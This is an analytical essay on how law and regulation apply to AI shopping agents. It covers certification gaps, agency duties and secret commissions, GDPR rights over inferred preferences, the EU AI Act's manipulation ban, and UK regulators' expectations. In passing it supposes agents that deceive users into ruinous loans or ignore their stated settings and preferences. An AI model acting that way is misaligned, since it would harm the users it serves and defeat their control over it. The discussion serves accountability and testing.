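Certification is also at an early stage. In future publications, EMVCo may consider "Know Your Agent" features, which would identify the agent in a payment and pass on relevant facts about it. Those facts could one day include a test result, but identifying an agent does not test how it behaves. Auditors can already certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, but it covers how an organization manages AI and sets no pass mark for an agent's choices. AIUC-1, a private scheme launched in 2025,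 includes technical testing of agents, but it focuses more on risks to the businesses that deploy them, such as data leaks, than on whether a shopper's agent follows the shopper's preferences.

There are good reasons not to set a pass mark for the rest yet. Researchers have only recently begun to test dependence and manipulation, and a poor test could become permanent once companies have built products around it. The cost of compliance could also favor the largest providers. These reasons apply less to labels, payment lists and retained model versions. Researchers need those to develop better tests, and a provider that doesn't collect them now can't recreate them later.

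### Loyalty and secret commissions

The law already deals with people who act for someone else while taking money from the other side. In *FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital Partners* (2014), the UK Supreme Court considered an adviser that negotiated a hotel purchase for its clients. The seller paid the adviser €10 million, which the adviser did not properly disclose to the clients. The court held that the money belonged to the clients, because an agent in that position may not profit secretly from its role.

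Not everyone who helps with a purchase owes this duty. In *Hopcraft v Close Brothers* (2025), the same court considered car dealers who arranged loans for their customers and took commission from the lenders. It held that the dealers had not undertaken to put the customers' interests first, since everyone could see that they were selling cars for their own profit. One customer, whose dealer received an undisclosed commission equal to 55% of the total charge for the credit, still won under a separate law on unfair credit relationships.

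An AI agent is not a legal person, so any duty would have to fall on a company. Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* calls it a key question whether AI agents are "agents" in the legal sense. A court might compare a shopping agent's provider with the hotel adviser or with the car dealer, probably depending on what the provider had promised. A provider that advertises "your personal assistant" suggests loyalty, but may disclaim it in the small print. A standard could remove the doubt by requiring providers to promise that the agent will act in the user's interest, and to state any exceptions before the user signs up.

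### Inferred data and the EU's ban on manipulation

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person. A record that a user likes leather therefore counts, even if the agent guessed it. Users can ask to see such data and have mistakes corrected, and they can object to its use for direct marketing. If a company did not collect the data from the user, it must give users who ask any available information about the source.

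These rights support much of what a label would contain, but they apply on request and do not require a label on each note. They also do not generally stop an agent from acting on a guess before the user has seen it. The right to move data to another service is narrower. It covers only data the person provided, and EU regulators' guidance excludes profiles that a company inferred. A user who switched to a new agent could take their declarations but might have to leave the old agent's guesses behind, and an auditor would want to find those guesses there.

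Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulation since February 2025. The ban covers an AI system only if all of these conditions hold:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These have the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
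4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

This ban probably wouldn't cover the false notice about the last pair of shoes. The notice may be ordinary web code with no AI behind it, and losing the right to return an $85 purchase is hardly significant harm. The ban would be much more likely to cover an agent that deceived its user into taking a ruinous loan. Proving the third condition for one person is hard because, as described earlier, a manipulated decision and a sincere one can look identical. For everyday purchases, general consumer law will probably be more useful, since it bans misleading statements whether or not they involve AI.

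### What regulators expect of consumer agents

In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the CMA tells businesses that they are as responsible for an AI agent's actions as for an employee's, even if another company designed the agent. It tells them to test the agent before using it, monitor it afterwards and fix problems quickly. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

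One of the CMA's examples, a comparison service, is close to a shopping agent. It asks customers for their preferences and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The CMA expects the results to match the customer's criteria, and the business to disclose how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. If the agent keeps including deals that don't match, the business should correct it. These expectations amount to a duty to comply with the customer's preferences, along with part of the disclosure needed to detect manipulation.

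The CMA (2026) went further in its statement on Meta's UK launch of Muse on 24 November. It told suppliers that consumers must be able to control an agent easily and know "what effect those choices will have on the agent's actions". That is very close to requiring that the agent's actions depend on the user's choices. If a user turns on "ask me before spending more than $50" and the agent behaves just as before, the supplier has misdescribed its product. A tester could show this by running the same purchases with the setting on and off.

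After talks with the CMA, Meta changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer to consumers. The CMA still plans to review how Muse works in practice, which is sensible because fair terms don't show how an agent behaves.

Other UK regulators are moving in the same direction. The Financial Conduct Authority set out what it expects from companies that offer financial agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which includes the FCA, the CMA and the data protection and communications regulators, explained how existing rules apply to personal agents in *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). According to *AI agents* (Neely, 2026), the data protection regulator holds that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The regulator is collecting evidence for guidance and a statutory code, and responses are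 due by 20 November, according to *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026). The code could be a good place to require labels on inferred preferences.

How a court would apply existing law to these agents is unsettled, even though regulators are confident that the law applies. The law firm CMS, in *AI shopping agents*, calls the answers under UK consumer law "uncertain and untested". Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds gaps in legal liability, especially for the developers of the underlying models. Those gaps matter when the shop, the agent's provider and the model's developer are three different companies. If the agent ignores a user's "no leather" preference because of a flaw in the model, the provider may be liable to the user even though it couldn't have seen the flaw. That risk gives the provider its own reason to demand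 test results from the developer before building a product on the model.
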